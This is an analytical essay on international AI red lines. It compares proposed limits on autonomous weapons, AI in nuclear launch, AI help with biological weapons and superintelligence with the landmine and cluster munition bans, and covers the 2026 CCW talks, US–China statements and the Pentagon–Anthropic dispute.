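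The call does not set a fixed list of red lines, but its main suggestions, according to Wikiwand's *Global call for AI red lines*, cover lethal autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. The signatories also want strong enforcement and an independent body to carry out the agreement. Canada's 1996 invitation was much simpler because it asked governments to give up one named weapon.

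More than 200 prominent people signed the call for AI red lines, including ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of state. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Other signatories have worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Baidu, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

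The Trump administration made its view of such agreements clear about six weeks later, though not in reply to the call. In its *Explanation of vote* at the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It was objecting to a resolution on military AI that only encouraged governments to address the risks and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to discuss them. The committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no. A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution.

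The diplomats said they welcomed talks on military AI outside the United Nations, and the Global Call does not require a UN agreement. But the diplomats objected to any "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, and an independent body enforcing red lines would probably count as one.

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. They discussed two of the suggested red lines that year, on autonomous weapons and on human control of military decisions. Both discussions had begun before the call was issued, so little of the credit for them can go to it.

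### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The main group campaigning for a treaty on these weapons is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition and had earlier helped to found the landmine campaign. Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban those that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

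Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 members can block a decision. In 2023 the members told a group of experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They added that this would not prejudge the instrument's nature, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records. A government could therefore help write the elements without agreeing that they should become a treaty.

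According to the Arms Control Association, Russian and American opposition to binding rules led supporters to try the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. The opposition therefore began before Trump's second term. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states backed the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

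These majorities have not led to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes the 2025 resolution for only urging the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban in 2016, but supporters chose to give the CCW one more year.

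### The September report

The expert group met for the last time from August 31 to the early hours of September 5, 2026. A majority of the governments supported the draft text, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the law of war already governs these weapons. India, Russia and Turkey took a similar view.

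The United States also formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft. One diplomat told Le Poidevin that this was a sign of American interest in reaching consensus. The requests do suggest that Washington cared about the draft's wording, even though the document would not bind it.

The group did agree on a report. In it, governments describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restrict systems that cannot comply. The United States accepted this text, since under the consensus rule it could have stopped it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what negotiators took out after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes:

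- references to the design and development of the weapons
- any law other than the law of war
- ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The first deletion matters because rules that cover only the use of autonomous weapons would let a government build and store them and decide later what to do with them. The United States kept roughly this freedom by staying outside the mine and cluster munition bans. The last deletion removed the properties that outsiders might have tested, as campaigners tested the official dud rates of cluster munitions.

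### The November conference

The CCW's members then had to decide what to do with the report at a review conference that opened in Geneva on November 16. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to start negotiations, including a narrow majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). Other counts of support are higher because they use a looser criterion. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument of some kind and about a dozen opposed.

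Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the week as supporters of a treaty gave ground:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" |
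| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text commits the members to two more years of talks. It leaves open whether the talks will lead to binding rules, and each member keeps its veto.

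Washington's role in this is less clear than the campaigners suggest. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, concludes that both powers got what they wanted. But by his own account, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions obstruction "largely by Russia". The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, from Reuters, also attributes the weakening to Russia, but lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. The United States may have been willing to block the stronger text itself, but Russia's objections made that unnecessary.

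Without pressure from other countries and campaigners, there would probably have been no talks, and the United States would not have endorsed a text affirming human control. There is no evidence that this pressure has changed any American weapon or the rules for using one.

Løvold wants supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to pursue one outside the CCW, as Norway did for cluster munitions. More governments back them than backed Norway when it started, but the United States could stay away from these talks too.

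### The Pentagon's own directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs American autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

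The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. "Appropriate" judgment can mean deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a human need not approve each attack. The directive exempts some systems from the senior reviews, including certain human-supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

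The 2023 revision was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update. The directive is a unilateral policy, and the Pentagon could replace it as quickly as Shanahan replaced the one percent rule on cluster munitions.

The Pentagon signed its original directive in November 2012, five months before Stop Killer Robots launched publicly, so the campaign cannot have caused it. Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban two days before the signing, too late to shape the directive. Some academics had raised the alarm earlier, and officials may have had them in mind. But the Pentagon also had its own reasons for the policy, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target endangers American troops. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, a decade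 after the campaign's launch, it kept the same basic standard and still did not ban anything.

American officials now use the directive as an argument against international rules. In their 2025 explanation of vote, they boasted that the Pentagon was the world's first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. In Reuters' *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had "not been convinced that existing law is insufficient" and that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than ordinary ones. The Pentagon made much the same argument for self-destructing mines. It may be right about autonomous weapons, but it is asking other governments to trust a standard that it wrote, interprets and can waive.

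### Nuclear decisions and the talks with China

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. A month earlier, Biden had issued a national security memorandum that prohibited using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

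The joint statement confirmed a policy the United States already had. China had resisted a public declaration, so foreign pressure does not explain the American position. Both governments also had an interest in the limit, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war and no president is likely to want to hand over the decision. The statement is not a treaty, and the two leaders set up no way to verify compliance. An outsider would find it very hard to tell how much a launch order depended on AI advice.

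A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of their nuclear weapons. Klare gives the committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The US vote fits the Trump administration's opposition to any UN role in AI, and does not show that the administration had given up the principle of human control. It suggests that the United States will accept a limit from its main rival that it refuses from a UN majority.

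Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He told CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to open an official dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*).

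They met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said they should keep AI "always under human control".

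If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it may be the broadest limit on military AI that the United States has accepted. Taken literally, it might go further than the Pentagon's directive, which allows a weapon to choose its own targets after launch. But "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching on the system, and without a text nobody can hold either government to the stricter meaning. In Geneva the same month, American diplomats opposed binding rules on the weapons that such a principle would most obviously cover.

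Nothing public connects the Shenzhen understanding to campaigners or allies. Bessent's explanation in May was about bargaining strength. Unlike a UN resolution, a deal with China also promises restraint by the rival that American planners worry about most.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other attempt to limit American military AI came from a supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were negotiating over a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

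According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because military policy or the law already covered both uses. This is doubtful for weapons, since Directive 3000.09 regulates fully autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. Even where a policy matches what a supplier wants, the Pentagon can change it without the supplier's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

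Anthropic would have had difficulty enforcing its limits. The company argued in court that it cannot control its models once the military deploys them on classified systems, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to honor the limits. The Pentagon, by contrast, claimed that Anthropic might cut off the service at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

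When the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, as MeriTalk reports, and the courts have disagreed:

- On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and temporarily blocked the government's measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).
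- On April 8, in the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war.
- On May 19, at a hearing in the same appeals court, one judge said she or he did "not see any evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part.
- In late August, a federal judge blocked the blacklisting. The government was expected to appeal, and the Washington case, over a separate designation under another law, was still pending, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

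The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. If Anthropic wins, it could compete for federal work again, but the Pentagon would not have to accept limits on how it uses AI.

Anthropic set the limits itself. Neither a treaty nor foreign investors forced it to, which makes the case different from Elbit's cancellation of its cluster shell. It also differs from Textron's exit from cluster bombs, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military under conditions. But the Pentagon had alternatives in all three cases. Axios reports that the other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused, so the military could get AI models without the limits.

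## Which AI red lines could restrain a great power that has not signed them?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the AI red line most like the Mine Ban Treaty, and it could do some good even if the United States did not join. A similar treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually every mental task, would do little, because most of the danger would come from the countries that did not join. Great powers are more likely to respect limits on AI in nuclear launch and biological weapons, mainly because those limits already serve their interests.

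### Conditions from the weapons record

American conduct on mines and cluster munitions suggests six conditions that help a ban influence a country outside it:

- Outsiders can see the victims and find physical evidence. Clearance teams counted duds in Kuwait and Lebanon, and critics used the counts to challenge official failure rates.
- The banned object is clearly defined. A trained deminer can say whether an army has laid antipersonnel mines.
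- The weapon has little military value, or the army can replace it. The United States most readily gave up long-lived mines, which its own commanders distrusted.
- Allies have leverage. Norway made the United States remove its mines from Norwegian territory.
- Few producers make the weapon. When Textron stopped making cluster bombs, American production ended.
- Harm falls as more countries comply. A country that stops laying mines protects people who live where it would have laid them, even if other countries carry on.

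In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) draw an overlapping list of conditions from cases ranging from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties. In their account, governments want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and usefulness counts most. The limit is more likely to last if its terms are clear, armies can obey it in practice, rivals can see who complies, and few countries need to agree. Whether it is legally binding seems to matter very little.

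They also argue that fear of retaliation in kind, rather than international disapproval, restrains an army in wartime. That fear explains little about American restraint on mines, since the insurgents the United States fought planted bombs whether or not it used mines. It could matter more for AI, where the rival would be China, which can build many of the same systems.

### How much can a treaty achieve without the leader?

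The last condition depends on how the harm arises, as two invented examples illustrate.

In the first, ten countries each lay mines that injure 100 people a year. If nine of them stop, injuries fall by 90 percent, from 1,000 a year to 100.

In the second, ten countries are developing AI that could cause a global catastrophe, and one catastrophe is enough to ruin everybody. The leader has a 30 percent chance of causing it, and each of the other nine has a 1 percent chance, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

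1 − (0.70 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 36%

| Who stops | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | About 36% |
| The nine others | 30% |
| Only the leader | About 9% |

If nine out of ten countries joined the treaty, the chance of a global catastrophe could fall by only about a sixth, or six percentage points. That would still be a large benefit, but the leading country alone could reduce the chance by more than four times as much.

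The examples differ in whether a single event is enough and in whether one country accounts for most of the danger. The second difference explains most of the gap. If each of the ten countries had a 4.4 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the total would again be about 36 percent, but it would fall to 4.4 percent if nine of them stopped. Similarly, if one country caused 80 percent of mine injuries, a treaty without it could prevent at most 20 percent of them.

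The calculation also assumes that each country's risk stays the same whatever the others do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of a leader and a follower six months behind. With the model's illustrative numbers, the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so the follower also slows down if the leader stops. But safety rules that only slow the leader may make things worse. In the model, some of them lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because the follower can catch up when both countries have highly capable systems.

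### Four red lines compared

The table gives a judgment on each condition for four proposed red lines.

| Condition | Weapons that choose human targets | AI authority over nuclear launch | AI help in making biological weapons | Superintelligent or self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims and physical evidence | Partly | No | No | No |
| Clearly defined object | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
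| Low or replaceable military value | No | Yes | Yes, for a great power | No |
| Allies with leverage | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, through chips |
| Few producers | No | Yes | For now | For now |
| Harm falls as more states comply | Yes | Only if nuclear-armed states comply | Only if the strongest developers comply | Only if the leaders comply |
| Likely effect of a treaty without the United States | Modest | Almost none | Small | Very small |

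### Weapons that choose human targets

Like mines, autonomous weapons do harm that adds up across the armies that use them, so each army that keeps a person in charge of its attacks could spare some civilians, whatever other armies do.

Evidence against autonomous weapons is harder to collect than evidence against mines. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, notes that mine campaigners could show the public real victims, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons are mostly warning about future ones. That difference is shrinking. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the weapons as already existing and spreading fast. But an investigator who finds the wreckage of a drone may be unable to tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

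A ban on weapons that choose targets without a human might not have covered the Tomahawk missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause. The investigation found that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses for targeting, had relied on old data that still listed the school as a military site. According to the paper, people deferred to the system, so they were still part of the decision.

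The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, which is narrower and clearer than a ban on all autonomy. But an army could comply with the wording of this ban by having a person approve each target with little scrutiny. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, describes reports that Israel used AI to generate targets in Gaza so quickly that the people approving them had little chance to think.

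The largest obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons is their military value. They can react faster than a human operator, keep working when the enemy jams their radio link, and operate with fewer soldiers. A ban only on targeting people would still let armies use them against tanks and missiles, much as the Mine Ban Treaty permits anti-vehicle mines. Armies would give up less under such a ban, but the loss would still be substantial because infantry now lead many of the attacks in Ukraine.

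There are also many producers, because a company can build an autonomous drone from civilian parts. Allies could refuse to host the weapons, as some did with mines, but Minor says Britain, France and Germany are among the governments cautious about leaving the consensus talks in Geneva.

### Comparing the campaign with earlier bans

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns to ban landmines and, in 1995, lasers designed to blind people permanently. They conclude that the newer campaign copied too much from the earlier ones. Its coalition-building and its work to educate diplomats suited the subject, but its message and its plans for a treaty suited it less well.

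The main mismatch is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, rather than a type of weapon. An autonomous version may look exactly like a remotely controlled one and cause the same wounds, so its opponents have no distinctive injury to point to. Mine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, and opponents of blinding lasers could describe an injury people already feared. The phrase "killer robots" also made the problem sound like science fiction.

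Campaigners also argued that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument implies the weapons are acceptable once machines can tell them apart. Manufacturers of cluster munitions exploited a similar weakness by answering complaints about duds with promises of better fuses.

The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging case because governments adopted it before the weapons had produced many victims. The Red Cross organised four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and the United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one. American negotiators got the narrower version they wanted, which covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Scharre and Lamberth add that armies gave up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. A ban can therefore succeed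 without visible victims, but this one needed an injury that people could easily picture and a substitute that armies could adopt with little loss.

Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, even if it chooses accurately. They also proposed a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a category of weapons, and majority voting in the CCW.

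The talks have since taken up human control, but not the ethical argument or majority voting. Majority voting would still do little to restrain the United States, because a new protocol binds only the governments that accept it.

Their second proposal, a duty of human control, fits the technology better than a ban on a category of weapon, but outsiders would have more trouble checking compliance. Anyone can condemn a mine on sight, but to judge whether an operator had enough time and information, outsiders would need military records that governments rarely release.

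### Should other governments go ahead without the great powers?

Wan and colleagues want the countries that support rules on autonomous weapons to copy the Oslo Process. They attribute its success to the lack of a veto, a goal agreed in advance and a two-year deadline. They concede that a treaty would not immediately bind the strongest armies but expect its standards to spread.

Minor, who sits on the steering group of Stop Killer Robots, makes the more practical argument that clear rules would give other governments a standard for judging American conduct. The rules would also make members' weapons more predictable, which would lower the risk that two automated systems escalate a clash before anyone intervenes. She argues that for this to work, the treaty needs to include countries that are developing autonomous weapons.

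Earlier campaigns also moved faster. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that supporters of the mine ban and of the cluster munition ban each left the CCW after one failed review conference. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two, and then through a third in November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already argued that progress inside the CCW was unlikely and that earlier disarmament treaties offered a better model.

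The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, doubts that a ban can count as successful if the countries that make or use the weapon stay out. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that a move outside the CCW was premature, because only 30 countries supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort as Canada had for mines. The first of their objections is much weaker now that about 130 countries favour some kind of binding instrument. The second still applies, because although several governments proposed negotiations inside the CCW in 2026, none is known to have invited the others to negotiate elsewhere.

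Kamnerdrat adds that France and Britain broke with the United States over mines, while no permanent member of the Security Council has done so over autonomous weapons. Timing may explain much of this difference. According to a course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the end of the Cold War had reduced the threats facing Western countries and left smaller ones freer to ignore the great powers. European governments now fear Russia and depend on American protection, and five of them have left the mine ban.

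A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be worth having even without the United States. Its members would restrain themselves, and it would give allies a legal reason to refuse some American weapons. Wan and colleagues expect stigma to achieve more than this, citing the "real reputational costs" that the cluster munition ban imposed on users. Those costs did not stop the United States from sending cluster shells to Ukraine, and American officials probably value autonomous weapons more than they valued cluster munitions.

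### AI authority over nuclear launch

A rule that humans must decide on any nuclear launch would be among the easiest for a great power to keep. A president would gain little by handing the decision to a machine, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth find that limits are easier to agree when few countries need to take part. They also mention rivals that held back without a formal agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union decided not to pursue neutron bombs.

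The red line that a human must give the order is fairly clear, but AI could weaken it without crossing it. If a president receives an AI-generated warning that missiles will land in six minutes, along with a recommended response, a human still gives the order. But the president might be unable to judge the warning independently, and no outsider could find out whether that was the case.

Campaigners and allies could do little to press a great power to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. By the time there were victims, it would be too late for a campaign. A treaty among governments without nuclear weapons would not directly reduce the risk, because they have no launch systems to give up. The United States already accepts the principle of human control and has affirmed it jointly with China, so the useful next step is to bring in the other nuclear-armed countries.

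### AI help in making biological weapons

The United States has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, so it has already renounced the weapons this red line concerns. It also has little reason to want them back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable and hard to control, and says that conventional weapons can replace them for most military purposes. A great power worries mainly that a terrorist group will use AI to make such a weapon, and limiting what AI systems will explain helps prevent that.

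Forbidden help is hard to define because the same knowledge can help a researcher design a vaccine and someone else make a virus more dangerous. A rule could require developers to test their models and block the riskiest answers, but governments would have to agree on the tests.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the governments it covers mostly regulate how people use AI, whereas the red lines debate is about what models can do. Negotiators would therefore struggle to find national rules to build on for the most severe dangers. But smaller countries have leverage over AI companies that they lacked over mine makers. American AI companies want to sell to their citizens, so a large market such as the European Union can demand safeguards as a condition of sale. American mine makers did not need European customers in the same way,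 because the Pentagon bought their mines.

Partial compliance would work badly here. If nine developers block dangerous answers and the tenth publishes an equally capable model, a terrorist can use the tenth. Restraint by the strongest developers would still delay the danger, because weaker models are less helpful. They would have to act before release, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of leading open models take up only about a terabyte.

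### Superintelligent or self-improving AI

The mine precedent is least useful for superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so there are no victims to photograph. A government that believes it can control such a system would expect enormous military and economic benefits, and existing weapons would be no substitute. The danger also comes disproportionately from the leading developers, as in the second invented example.

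Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Leaders who believed their own project carried that risk might well stop, even without a treaty. But leaders may disagree about how dangerous it is, or believe a rival will build the system anyway.

Defining the banned activity is another problem. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which seeks a halt to superintelligence development, discusses limiting the computing power used to train a model. A numerical limit is easier to check than a word like "superintelligent". But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

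Allies could in principle exert real pressure, because a few suppliers provide the most advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines. The only maker of the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch, and Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would deny non-members the chips that could lead to superintelligence. Denying the United States those chips would be a far stronger measure than anything allies tried over mines.

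Allies would probably not try to withhold chips from the United States. Germany would not even block American cluster shells from crossing its territory, and Taiwan depends much more heavily on American protection. Washington also has vast numbers of chips already and could retaliate. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, adds that restrictions push production elsewhere. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls on China, the Chinese company SMIC was making chips that the controls were meant to stop it from making. The delay may still be valuable, but SMIC's progress suggests that such leverage weakens with use.

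Other proposals rely on harsher enforcement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement includes sanctions and, if other methods fail, targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Such threats might be credible when a coalition led by the United States and China makes them against a smaller country, but a coalition of smaller countries could not credibly make them against the United States.

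Even an agreement that included both leading powers might depend heavily on their goodwill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pact between NATO's members and China in which neither side has the technical means to shut down the other's computers, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The record on mines and cluster munitions suggests that reputation alone would be a weak restraint if they badly wanted frontier AI.

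*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. International control of AI would face some of the same obstacles as the failed 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy, but joint safety research might succeed. Joint research would be easier for Washington to accept, though it would not stop anyone from building the system.

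### Who could check?

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. By their count, governments created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. This trend is unfavorable for AI inspections, but formal inspection is not always necessary. Scharre and Lamberth point out that rivals mainly need to be able to see what each other is doing, for example by satellite. Mines met that requirement fairly well because deminers, journalists and villagers could all find them.

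The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments may violate a ban even when nearly every country has joined it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification and that governments have notoriously violated it.

For the moment, superintelligence may be the easiest of the four red lines to monitor. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, most of which are in a relatively small number of large data centres. Huge data centres are hard to hide, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that border guards would have more trouble detecting smuggled chips than smuggled nuclear material, because chips do not give off radiation.

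This advantage has two limits. A finished model can run on a few chips, so inspectors have to catch a dangerous project during training. Outsiders may be able to photograph an American data centre from space, but they need the US government's permission to find out what its computers are doing, and a treaty without the United States would not provide that permission.

### How long would a rule stay useful?

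Governments signed the mine ban 14 months after Canada invited them to, and mines hardly changed in that time. AI may change so quickly that rules for it are out of date before they take effect.

Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules on what a weapon is intended to do, since technical details change. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. A requirement that humans decide whom to attack, or whether to launch nuclear weapons, would probably stay relevant longer than a list of forbidden sensors or programs.

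A computing limit on superintelligence has no such protection. In Gan's model, the leader and the follower agree to pause, but their stocks of chips go on doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but fewer than six if it cheated after two years. With the model's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test, but the model gives a reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

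### What happens when the need is greatest?

Biden set aside his limits on antipersonnel mines when Ukraine needed help against Russian infantry. AI red lines would come under similar but stronger pressure. The incentive to break them would be strongest when an army was losing a war and could let its drones attack without waiting for an operator, or when a government in a pause feared its rival was about to build superintelligence.

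Rules with exceptions are especially likely to fail. Scharre and Lamberth find that limits on bombing cities and on submarine attacks collapsed because they allowed the weapons in some circumstances, which militaries then widened. The Hoover Institution sees a related weakness in the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which many colonial powers claimed applied only to wars between Europeans. An AI rule that allowed machines to choose human targets in "exceptional circumstances" would be open to similar reinterpretation.

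Fear of retaliation might restrain a great power that stigma does not. China has at times expressed support for some kind of ban on autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, while its army races to automate its operations. If each side expected the other to match any step it took, both might prefer a limit. But neither can easily see what software the other's weapons are running, so each may assume the worst.

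Few limits on software are as hard to reverse as the destruction of a stock of mines or shells. An update could let a drone attack without its operator's approval, and a developer could remove a safeguard against biological questions almost as quickly. A limit on data centres comes closest, since a country that abandoned it would need time to build new ones. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. Partly for that reason, Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, two months less than the Mine Ban Treaty requires. A great power that never joined would not have to give notice.
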